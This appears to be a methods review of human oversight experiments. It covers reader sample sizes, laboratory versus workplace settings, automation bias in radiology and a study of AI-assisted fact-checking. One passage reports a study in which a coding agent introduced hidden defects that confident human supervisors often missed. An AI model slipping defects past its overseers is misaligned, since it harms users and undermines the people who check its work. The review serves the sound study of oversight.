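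These calculations assume that each reader works both with and without the aid. If different people work in each arm, differences in their skill no longer cancel out. In the aorta example, a study with separate groups would need 20 readers instead of eight. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* used separate groups. Each person reviewed 12 cases and each group produced 204 reviews, which implies 17 people per group. If people's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error from these differences alone would be about ±5.6 points, slightly more than the experiment's 5.3-point gain. The true spread may have been smaller, but giving each person more cases would not have reduced this source of error.

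### Treating the readers as a sample

Statisticians call readers "fixed" if the conclusion is meant to apply only to the people in the study, and "random" if those people stand for a larger population. A fixed-reader analysis leaves out V_reader/*R*, so it produces narrower intervals from the same data. In the aorta example, a study with five fixed readers would need 126 cases instead of 213.

The fixed analysis is correct for some purposes. If a company's six reviewers will do all its reviewing, it can reasonably ask whether an aid helps those six, though the answer may change when one of them leaves. Researchers go wrong when they analyse readers as fixed and then draw conclusions about people in general. Hillis and Schartz complain that authors "all too often" fail to say which population their conclusions cover.

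In a hypothetical study, six people each judge 1,000 AI outputs with an aid and 1,000 without. They are right about 75% of the time, and the aid raises their accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points. An analyst who treats all 12,000 judgments as independent will report a margin of about ±1.5 points, for an apparent range of 3.5 to 6.5. If the benefit varies between people as in the table, the margin for other people like them is at least ±8.4 points, so the interval runs from −3.4 to 13.4 or wider. Even if the true average gain were exactly 5 points, the aid would make about a quarter of people less accurate, assuming the benefits follow a bell curve.

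Some oversight researchers account for differences between participants, but only partly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested whether several forms of AI assistance misled human raters when the AI model was wrong. Its statistical model had a "random intercept" for each participant, which accounts for differences in overall accuracy but not in how easily people are misled. If people do differ in how easily they are misled, the standard errors may be too small. The strongest result (*z* = −4.4) would probably remain significant in an analysis that included this difference, but one with *p* = .042 might not.

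At the opposite extreme, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had 507 participants, each of whom judged only once. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The participants were split across five experiments, and these percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges. With one judgment per person, nobody can mistake a few people's habits for a general effect, but the researchers also can't tell how much the benefit of debate varies from person to person. The claims came from only ten scientific topics, so the choice of topics may be a larger source of error than the choice of people.

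Small reader pools are normal in medical imaging. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* reviewed 79 studies of how much people disagree when they interpret the same images. The median study had four observers, and nearly half had two or three. Only ten of the 79 gave any reason for their sample size.

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, "preferably more", for conclusions about readers in general. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* cites this advice to support its panel of four consultants, four senior radiologists and nine residents. Four readers may be enough to calculate an interval, but the interval can be very wide, as the table shows.

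Studies with small reader pools can also appear to disagree when their results are similar. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* describes two studies, one in the United States and one in Japan, each with six radiologists. In each study, AI assistance raised the average AUC by 0.023, and five of the six readers improved. The result was statistically significant in one study (*P* = .02) but not in the other (*P* = .18). This difference in significance doesn't show that the aid works in one country and not in the other.

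In a study with three readers, one reader can produce most of the average effect. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists checked children's X-rays for a type of bowel obstruction, and their average specificity rose by 15.9 points with AI. One radiologist, who had started far below the other two, improved by 37.6 points, so the others improved by about 5 points on average. The improvement a hospital should expect depends on which of these radiologists its own resemble.

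### Who gains most from AI

If researchers knew which traits make an aid more useful, they could predict how much a new group of people would benefit. In *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2025) propose that people benefit more when they have low ability and are well calibrated, meaning they judge their own ability accurately. A person who is often wrong has more to gain from a good adviser, but only if they know when to take the advice.

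The participants were workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They judged from photographs whether people were over or under 21. Access to AI raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on average. The gain was 2.2 points smaller for each standard deviation of extra ability and 1.4 points larger for each standard deviation of better calibration.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (June 2026), Daniel Martin, one of the original researchers, tested whether the pattern holds among experts. Martin reanalysed an experiment in which 68 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, giving 11,420 paired assessments. Martin used half the patients to measure each radiologist's unaided ability and calibration, and the other half to measure how much AI helped.

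The average gain was only 1.8 points, but it varied with both traits in the expected directions. For radiologists one standard deviation above or below average on each trait, the fitted gains were:

| | Good calibration | Poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | +5.1 points | +1.4 points |
| High ability | +2.2 points | −1.5 points |

The evidence is moderate for calibration (*p* = 0.043) and weak for ability (*p* = 0.124). The study is less precise than one might expect from 11,420 assessments, because measuring differences between people requires many people, and there were only 68. By Martin's own calculation, the study could reliably detect an ability effect only if it was at least 2.7 points per standard deviation, which is larger than the effect in the original experiment.

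The published standard error also implies that the radiologists' measured gains had a standard deviation of roughly 5.5 points, some of which is measurement noise, so the 8 points assumed above may be too high for a task like this one. Even with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, a study with six readers would have an interval of about ±5.8 points, three times the average gain.

A larger analysis of data from the same experiment casts doubt on ability as a predictor. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) covered 140 radiologists, 33 of whom seem to be among Martin's 68. AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. Unaided skill did not predict who would benefit, and neither did years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging or familiarity with AI tools.

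Yu and colleagues also show how easily researchers can find a false link between low skill and large gains. A radiologist who has bad luck on some unaided cases will probably do better on the same cases with AI, even if the AI is useless. Yu and colleagues found a strong association when they measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases, as Martin also did.

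Yu's group measured how far radiologists' stated probabilities were from the truth across 15 conditions, while Martin counted right and wrong answers on two broad ones, so both analyses can be correct. A Japanese approval study of software for finding aneurysms also supports a link with experience. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reports that the gain was about twice as large for radiologists with under five years' experience as for the others (0.050 against 0.023 on a summary score of accuracy). It is well established that people differ in how much they gain, but much less certain that we can predict who will gain most.

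In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect into its code. Participants often missed the defects while remaining highly confident, which is worrying for the oversight of coding agents if calibration matters.

### Who takes part, and who would do the work

Most participants in oversight experiments are people researchers can reach and afford, such as online workers and university debaters. In the court experiment, the stand-ins for court staff received $100 gift cards and free dinners. In practice, overseers would be engineers, court staff or specialists who know the subject, do the work every day and answer for their mistakes.

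Medical studies can recruit participants who better match the people they stand for. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used 22 accredited readers from the British screening programme, who had 3 to 36 years of experience and read about 6,000 examinations a year on average. AI oversight has no equivalent register of qualified overseers to sample from.

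Results from laypeople may still be informative about experts. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions use crowdworkers or other non-experts. They tested eight practising radiologists on prostate scans and found the same pattern as in studies of crowdworkers: people did better with AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself, because they ignored too much good advice. This gives some reason to think that the direction of an effect can carry over to experts, though eight people are too few to show whether its size carries over too. The eight were also volunteers, recruited through interest forms at a radiology conference and through friends and colleagues.

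How much judges gain from debate depends on their beliefs as well as their expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, mainstream judges gained more than sceptics did, and Carro and colleagues found that judges who began with low confidence gained more than confident ones. Both research teams chose how many judges of each kind to recruit, so their overall averages partly reflect that choice. An organisation with a different mix of overseers should expect a different average.

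### When a small pool misleads in one direction

If researchers draw six people at random from those who will do the work, their estimate will be noisy but not biased. It is as likely to be too low as too high, so averaging several such studies will bring it closer to the truth.

Averaging does not help if participants differ from future overseers in ways that affect how much they benefit. Volunteers who are curious about AI may try harder to use it well. Recruits who know little about the task may gain more than professionals would, which could partly explain why Caplin's participants gained over three times as much as Martin's radiologists (although the tasks and the AI systems also differed). Such recruits could also gain less, since some aids may be useful only to people who know enough to act on them. A larger sample from the same source would have the same bias but a narrower interval,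 which would make the biased estimate look more certain.

Removing participants because of their scores causes a subtler bias. Researchers excluded the two top scorers from the first sandwiching experiment. If those two were partly lucky, the remaining participants were on average slightly unlucky, and their unaided scores understate their ability, which makes the benefit of assistance look larger. This bias is unlikely to explain gains of 18 and 28 points, but it could account for much of a 3-point gain.

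Selective publication turns random error into bias even when the participants are representative. Suppose an aid's true benefit is 2 points and many teams test it, each with six readers whose gains have a standard deviation of 8 points. A team's result will be statistically significant only if its average gain is more than 8.4 points. If journals publish only significant benefits, every published figure will be at least four times the true benefit. With sixty readers per team, the published figures would average about 2.9 points.

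*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05, and cites evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicate. The stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but without more readers it would make the exaggeration worse. A six-reader study of the same aid would then have to measure a gain of nearly 16 points to count as a success.

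The effect of selective publication on oversight research is hard to estimate. Some researchers report disappointing findings, as Parrish's and Recchia's groups did. But companies also run oversight experiments on their own products, and outsiders can't tell how many of those experiments are never released.

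## Artificial settings: missing context, low stakes and knowing one is tested

Even a large, representative group of people may behave differently in an experiment than at work. *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2012) identified four features of mammography test sets that make them an uncertain guide to clinical work: scrutiny of the person reading the mammograms, an artificial environment, oversimplified answers and the share of cases with cancer. Apart from the share of cases with the condition being tested for, a laboratory differs from a workplace in at least six ways. The table gives the direction in which each difference should shift the results, based on reasoning alone.

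| Feature of the laboratory | Absolute performance | Measured benefit of an aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missing background information | Lower | Larger if the aid supplies what is missing, otherwise about the same |
| Generous time | Higher | Smaller if the aid mainly speeds up searching, larger if people need time to check its claims |
| No real consequences | Lower, because people make less effort | Larger if the aid makes up for low effort, smaller if people don't bother to use it |
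| No competing work | Higher | Smaller if the aid makes up for lapses of attention, larger if using it well takes attention |
| Knowing one is being tested | Higher, because people take more care | Larger if people check the aid more carefully, smaller if they also do better without it |
| A correct answer settled in advance | Higher, because unclear cases drop out | Larger if the aid is best on clear-cut cases |

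Some of these features raise performance and others lower it, so no standard correction can convert a laboratory score into a workplace score. Their effect on an aid's benefit is even harder to predict, because each feature can change how people work both with the aid and without it.

### Do radiologists read better in the clinic?

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had originally judged in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. The researchers compared the laboratory recommendations for both groups of mammograms with the original clinical ones. The radiologists performed better in the clinic (*P* = .035) and differed less from one another there (*P* < .01). Laboratory studies can therefore understate how well people do their jobs and exaggerate the differences in skill between them.

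Radiologists in the studies by Gur and by Rutter and Taplin may have done worse in the laboratory because they had less information there. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in Gur's study had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In Rutter and Taplin's earlier comparison, clinic readers had ultrasound and magnified images that the test left out. Lower effort is also an obvious explanation, since no patient was waiting for the result.

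Soh and colleagues gave each of ten expert readers from an Australian screening programme 200 mammograms that the reader had reported in the previous five years. Five readers reread their cases once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory, at least four months apart. Both times they could see the woman's earlier mammograms, where these existed. The other five reread theirs in the laboratory without the earlier mammograms.

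The researchers measured agreement with the original clinical decisions using Kendall's *W*, which has a maximum of 1. Agreement was 0.72 for rereading in the clinic, 0.73 in the laboratory, and 0.69 in the laboratory without earlier mammograms. When five more experts read one set twice under identical laboratory conditions, the agreement between their two readings was 0.77. The researchers concluded that test sets can describe the clinical performance of a group reasonably well if readers have the earlier mammograms.

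These values look higher than they should, because two completely unrelated readings would produce a *W* of about 0.5. For a pair of readings,

*W* = (1 + *r*)/2

where *r* is the rank correlation between them. The correlation between clinic and laboratory decisions was therefore only about 0.45. But it was only 0.54 when nothing about the setting changed, so most of the disagreement seems to be the ordinary inconsistency of people judging difficult images twice.

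Sensitivity tended to be higher in the tests than in the original clinical readings, contrary to what Gur's result would suggest. The difference was not statistically significant, and the choice of cases could have produced it. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had caught in the clinic and ten they had missed, which set clinical sensitivity at about 50%. If some of those misses were momentary lapses, readers might, on a second reading, find 90% of the cancers they had caught before and 40% of those they had missed. Sensitivity would then rise to 65% without any change in the setting. If most of the cancers in a set had been caught in the clinic, the same process would make sensitivity look worse in the laboratory. Such comparisons are therefore weak evidence about whether readers find more cancers in the laboratory or in the clinic.

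Where radiologists take a test probably matters little. *Radiologist Self-training* covers 335 Australian radiologists who read test sets either at a workshop or at their own workplace, and reports no significant overall difference between the two settings. However, both groups knew they were taking a test.

Lower scores caused by harder cases can also look like a laboratory effect. In Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, 83 American radiologists had an average sensitivity of 69% on test sets and 87% in their own practices. Their average specificity was 74% on the tests and 91% in practice. But when radiologists, mostly different ones, had originally read the test mammograms in clinics, their sensitivity was almost the same (73% to 83%, depending on the set) as in the test (72% to 83%). The test radiologists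 seem to have scored below their usual level because the test mammograms were harder than the ones they usually read.

A test that misstates absolute performance might still show which readers are best. Miglioretti and colleagues found little sign of this across all their test sets. The correlations between test and clinical performance were about 0.15 and not clearly different from zero. For sets whose cancers were fewer and harder to see, the correlation for sensitivity was 0.46. *The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set*, a study of 452 readers in the English screening programme, found correlations of 0.15 to 0.26. These are not strong, although the paper describes them that way, but they probably understate the true relationship because chance affects clinical records too. A reader with the minimum caseload of 4,500 women would find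 about 35 cancers, and chance alone would commonly move that number up or down by six. Readers who had done unusually badly on a test found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in practice, compared with 7.9 for the others.

None of these studies compared aided with unaided reading both in the laboratory and in practice, so they show how much a laboratory setting can change the results in one arm of an experiment, but not whether that change cancels out when the two arms are compared.

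### When context is missing

One large experiment did vary both the AI assistance and the background information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI system's estimated probability of each condition, and sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had used only the X-ray. Martin and Yu's group took their data on individual differences from this experiment.

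Five chest specialists set the reference standard. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's stated probability was from it. For example, a radiologist who gave 30% to a condition the specialists judged present had an error of 0.7. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226.

Clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by an estimated 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, so a reduction of more than about 2% is unlikely. Yet the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Martin found a small gain when scoring answers as right or wrong, so the AI may have helped slightly by that measure.

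In these results, the effect of the AI differed by only 0.001 (standard error 0.005) between radiologists' readings with the history and those without it. Withholding the history made radiologists slightly worse, by almost the same amount with and without the AI. This is good evidence that an unrealistic experiment can still measure the benefit of an aid correctly. The result might have been different for an aid that could read the history itself, because it would have made up for the information withheld from the radiologists.

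The benefit of the history is also less certain than it looks. The specialists who set the standard had read the same notes, which may be why radiologists who saw the notes agreed with the specialists more often. When Agarwal and colleagues used a standard built from other participants' readings of the X-rays alone, the history no longer reduced the error. That standard may be worse, since it leaves out evidence such as a persistent cough, which can help explain a shadow on the lung. But whether information appears to help can depend on who sets the standard and what they know.

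### Counting the same evidence twice

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probability estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent but fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

More evidence would not, on average, make someone less accurate if they combined all of it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to radiologists giving too little weight to the AI's evidence and treating it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

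Suppose that 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as likely to appear in a patient with pneumonia as in one without it. The odds become 4 to 4, and the correct probability is 50%. The AI also gives 50%, based on the same shadow, so the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 4, and arrives at 80%.

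The researchers' preferred model of the radiologists' reasoning was approximately

log odds with the AI = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log odds without the AI

where the strength of the evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction would change the odds for someone who had not seen the X-ray. In the pneumonia example it is four. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist ends up at 59% instead of 80%. Giving the AI too little weight has therefore limited the damage from counting the shadow twice.

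Suppose instead that the AI had found a different sign of pneumonia, equally strong and unrelated to the shadow. The correct probability would be 80%, but the same radiologist would again say 59%. People who reason this way overreact when the AI repeats what they already know and underreact when it provides new information. Telling them to trust the AI more would fix the second error but worsen the first.

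This may also explain why uncertain predictions did harm. The specialists judged the main conditions present in only about 15% of cases, so an AI prediction of 40% looks like evidence of disease, even if it is based on features the radiologist has already considered and dismissed.

The explanation is less certain than the average result because the researchers had planned the main comparison in advance but not the procedure for choosing among models of reasoning, and the weights varied between radiologists. About 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. Still, the chosen model reproduced the losses on uncertain cases, while a model that included only the underweighting mistake predicted improvement everywhere. From these data, the researchers calculate that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. They leave open whether the same holds for generative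 AI.

An overseer of AI could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an engineer notices an odd line in some AI-written code, and an AI critic then objects to that line for the same reason. The engineer may then count one reason for doubt as two. Agreement can also make the engineer too confident in the code if the engineer and the critic both approve it because they read the same reassuring comment in it.

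The judges in Michael and colleagues' debate experiment could not see the story, so they had almost no evidence of their own to count twice. This may have made debate look better than it would with an overseer who can read everything. No one seems to have measured double-counting in an oversight experiment, so this is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by recording a judge's probability estimate before and after an AI adviser repeats a point the judge has already made.

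### Stakes and scrutiny

The fact that a missed error in an experiment harms nobody may matter less than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues offered a random selection of their radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and found no significant difference in accuracy between them and the others. Overall, participants also did about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays at Stanford's hospital. Both groups disagreed with the specialists on about 19% of the main judgments, and the margin of error on the difference was about three percentage points.

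That comparison required the researchers to turn written hospital reports into yes-or-no answers. Counting "uncertain" reports as negative made no difference to the main judgments, but it put the participants about two points behind the hospital radiologists across all the conditions the AI covered. Even so, the results show no sign of a large drop in effort, perhaps because the participants were professionals doing remote work much like their usual work, on a similar screen and for a fee per case.

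Low stakes could still change how people use an aid. Radiologists who could earn the bonus moved further towards the AI's predictions than the others did (0.054 vs 0.033), but a joint test of all the bonus's effects on this measure was not significant (*P* = .17). If the difference is real, people who care more about being right may rely more on the AI, and an experiment without incentives would understate that reliance.

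A bonus is also a poor substitute for the threat of a lawsuit. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tried to imitate legal exposure. They showed radiologists chest X-rays with results from a fake AI system that was deliberately wrong in 12 of 90 cases. In one session they said that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not.

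In eight of the wrong cases, the AI called a healthy patient abnormal. Radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up scans in 86% of these readings when they believed that the AI's result would stay on file, and in 80.5% when they believed it would not (*P* = .03). The researchers suggest that agreeing with a recorded result feels safer, because a record of the disagreement could be used against a doctor who turns out to be wrong. But they analysed only five radiologists, or 40 readings in each condition, so the difference is about two readings. An effect in this direction is plausible and would mean that people defer to an AI more often at work than in laboratory studies, but its size is close to unknown.

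The pressure on someone overseeing AI depends on which mistakes they are blamed for. An engineer who overrules an automated check and causes an outage will have to explain why, as will one who delays a release by blocking harmless changes. Study participants judging reading-comprehension questions face neither risk.

Knowing that one is being tested is hard to separate from caring about the outcome. Bernstein and colleagues disguised the purpose of their study and, to encourage effort, told the radiologists that senior colleagues would compare their performance. One of the six guessed that the study was about the readers' own behaviour, and the researchers excluded that person from the analysis. Evans and colleagues found a higher miss rate in the clinic, which fits the idea that people take more care in a test, but prevalence also differed between the two settings.

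Knowing that they are being tested can also make people less careful. The testers Anthropic hired knew they were being evaluated. A tester who sees a command to delete a database may approve it, reasonably assuming that no company would risk a real database in an exercise. A developer working on their own project can't assume this, so the 13.6% refusal rate could be too low an estimate for ordinary users. It could also be too high if the testers were paying closer attention than developers usually do.

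### Deadlines and other work

Experiments usually give people one task and enough time to do it. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit, and their radiologists averaged 2.8 minutes per patient. Seeing the AI's predictions made them about 4% slower. The delay hardly matters in an experiment, but a radiologist with a full list would have to take the time from something else. Bernstein and colleagues note that their participants often read the X-rays on days set aside for research or administration, and were probably less tired than during a clinical shift.

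Laboratory studies can also have people use AI more continuously than they would at work. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system for diagnosing mouth lesions with ten dental specialists, whose complaints were more informative than their scores. The specialists said that they would normally examine the patient and consider factors such as braces, smoking and age. They would consult an AI mainly on difficult cases, rather than on one photograph after another. The researchers cite work suggesting that making many decisions in a row may itself encourage over-reliance on the AI. If so, some of the over-reliance seen in laboratories would not occur in a clinic.

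Ten interviews can show what an experiment left out, but not how much it mattered. An unbroken run of decisions is also quite realistic for some kinds of oversight, even if it is artificial for others. A developer who approves dozens of commands in an afternoon works more like a laboratory participant than like a dentist with a patient.

Most human oversight experiments also differ from ordinary work because they are short. Recchia's second study gave people about 20 minutes per question, far longer than most, but each question still stood alone. An engineer who has worked on a project for a year knows which parts are fragile, which shortcuts colleagues have taken and what the software is for. This knowledge should help the engineer spot more errors unaided, which leaves less for an AI assistant to add. It might also make the assistant more useful, because the engineer can tell which of its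 warnings matter. In the radiology study, the effects of context and AI simply added together, which gives some reason to expect that neither of these opposing influences will dominate. However, a patient's history is a page of notes, which provides much less context than a year of experience.

### The price of a known answer

Researchers need a right answer to score accuracy, so they choose cases that have one. This can make people look more accurate. When Agarwal and colleagues kept only the 73% of judgments on which their specialists clearly favored one answer, the radiologists' average error without the AI or the patient history fell from 0.226 to 0.138. The estimated effect of the AI hardly changed (from +0.003 to +0.007).

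Results from oversight experiments may not carry over to practice, because the experiments use tasks with errors that someone can point to, such as exam questions, stories with an agreed answer and summaries with a planted flaw. At work, an overseer may have to decide whether a research plan is sensible or whether a piece of software will be easy to maintain, and experts may disagree about both. An AI critic that is good at finding definite mistakes would look more useful in the experiments than it would be for these judgments. The overseer may also never learn which decisions were wrong, and so never learn when to trust the critic.

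There is still a strong case for artificial tasks. If a reviewer approves 1,000 AI-written changes and nobody reports a problem, the changes may all be sound, or the reviewer may have missed faults that nobody has noticed yet. Lehman's study of ordinary practice could count missed cancers because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time and is recorded in a registry. There is no comparable registry for AI systems' errors.

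Even with a registry, data on individual radiologists' sensitivity accumulate slowly in practice. The radiologists for whom Miglioretti and colleagues could estimate clinical sensitivity had read, on average, only 26 mammograms with cancer in three years. At a sensitivity of 87%, 26 cases give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for an individual radiologist. With a test set, radiologists can read as many mammograms with cancer in an afternoon, and they can all read the same ones.

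Artificially hiding a story from the judge is also useful because, like sandwiching, it creates a gap in knowledge while researchers still know the correct answer. Questions that no human expert could answer would be closer to the task that worries researchers most, but they could not tell whether the judge had answered correctly.

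## Automation bias and how oversight changes with use

Most of the oversight experiments described so far gave people one session with an AI assistant. A worker may use the same assistant every day for years, and the quality of their checking can change over that time. A wrong suggestion can lead them within seconds to a mistake they would not have made alone. They tire over an hour or two of approving the assistant's output. They may come to trust it and check less after weeks in which it rarely fails, and over months they may lose the skill to do the task without it.

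A one-session experiment can show how people respond to wrong suggestions and perhaps how they tire, but it ends before trust and skill have had much time to change. Growing trust alters the assistance effect by changing how people work with the aid. Fading skill lowers their unaided performance, so a later comparison of aided and unaided work can make the aid look more useful than it is.

### Following wrong advice

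Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

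| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap of 60 percentage points does not measure how much harm wrong advice did. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. If the very experienced group would have rated 65% correctly without help, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. On that assumption, the fake system improved their accuracy across the 40 mammograms by about six points.

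Someone who copied every AI suggestion would have scored 70% on the 40 mammograms. At the accuracies in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have scored about 62%, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Only the very experienced group did at least as well as copying, and it had only five radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

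In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than the one in the experiment, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but it is not good evidence of how often this happens in screening.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed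 at 19. The counts suggest that each group contained three people, so the apparent immunity of very experienced readers is based on only three of them.

A missing warning can mislead people too. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British screening programme judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these images less often and more briefly. The study had only ten readers, and its test set contained an unusual number of AI errors. But the result is consistent with Taplin's data on computer-aided detection, in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it. An engineer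 might likewise skim code because an AI critic flagged nothing in it.

Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In one trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI received AI suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it. The problem may not be specific to AI. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

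### Which parts of an AI's answer mislead people

An AI assistant can give a verdict, a confidence score, an argument or just the evidence it has found. Researchers at Google DeepMind compared these forms of help in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They recruited people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already set the reference standard for all 1,918 sentences.

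The assistant was another AI model that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence score. Its verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences, while unaided participants were right 75.1% of the time.

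The AI did much worse on the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of unaided participants was right on 71.3%. The researchers therefore proposed that an organisation accept the AI's confident verdicts and send the rest of the sentences to people. They then tested ways to help people judge those sentences.

The study had ten conditions, with about 72 participants in each. One group worked unaided. A second saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results and selected quotations. A fourth saw two complete AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which amounts to a one-round debate. The other six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

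Only the search results with quotations reliably raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. Comparing accuracy when the AI's verdict was right with accuracy when it was wrong suggests why.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
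| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in the row.) Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but much worse than people with no help when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. People who saw only quotations had to draw their own conclusions, and a quotation can be accurate and relevant even when the AI has misread it.

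Confidence scores did not protect participants from automation bias in DeepMind's experiment, although RSNA had listed them as a possible safeguard. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided participants. Those who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse, though the difference between these two results is small. Every score in this part of the experiment was 62% or lower, so participants followed verdicts labelled as only slightly better than chance.

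Debate had no reliable effect. Participants in that condition saw twice as much text as those in any other, and the researchers suspect that many ignored it. In a separate test, participants who scored at least 80% earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The bonus seemed to raise unaided accuracy on sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw its reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

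The best form of help depends on how often the AI is wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the fuller help would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was wrong on fewer than about 26% of sentences. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the doubtful sentences and 12.3% of the whole set. An organisation might therefore prefer the fuller help if its staff check everything, but not if they check only the doubtful cases or if its main aim is to catch the AI's errors.

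When the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people with quotations voted on the rest, accuracy over the full set was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the AI with unaided people. This is one of the few experiments in which people and an AI together clearly beat the AI alone. However, the quotations may not account for all of the two-point gain over unaided people, because many of the people who used them had taken part in earlier rounds and had become better at fact-checking.

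### When practice removes the benefit

DeepMind's third wave of experiments drew on the same pool of participants after they had gained more practice. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% on the doubtful sentences.

The quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The most leading help, which combined quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now reduced accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. If the researchers had stopped after the second wave, they would have reported that quotations help by six points and that the most leading help does no harm on average.

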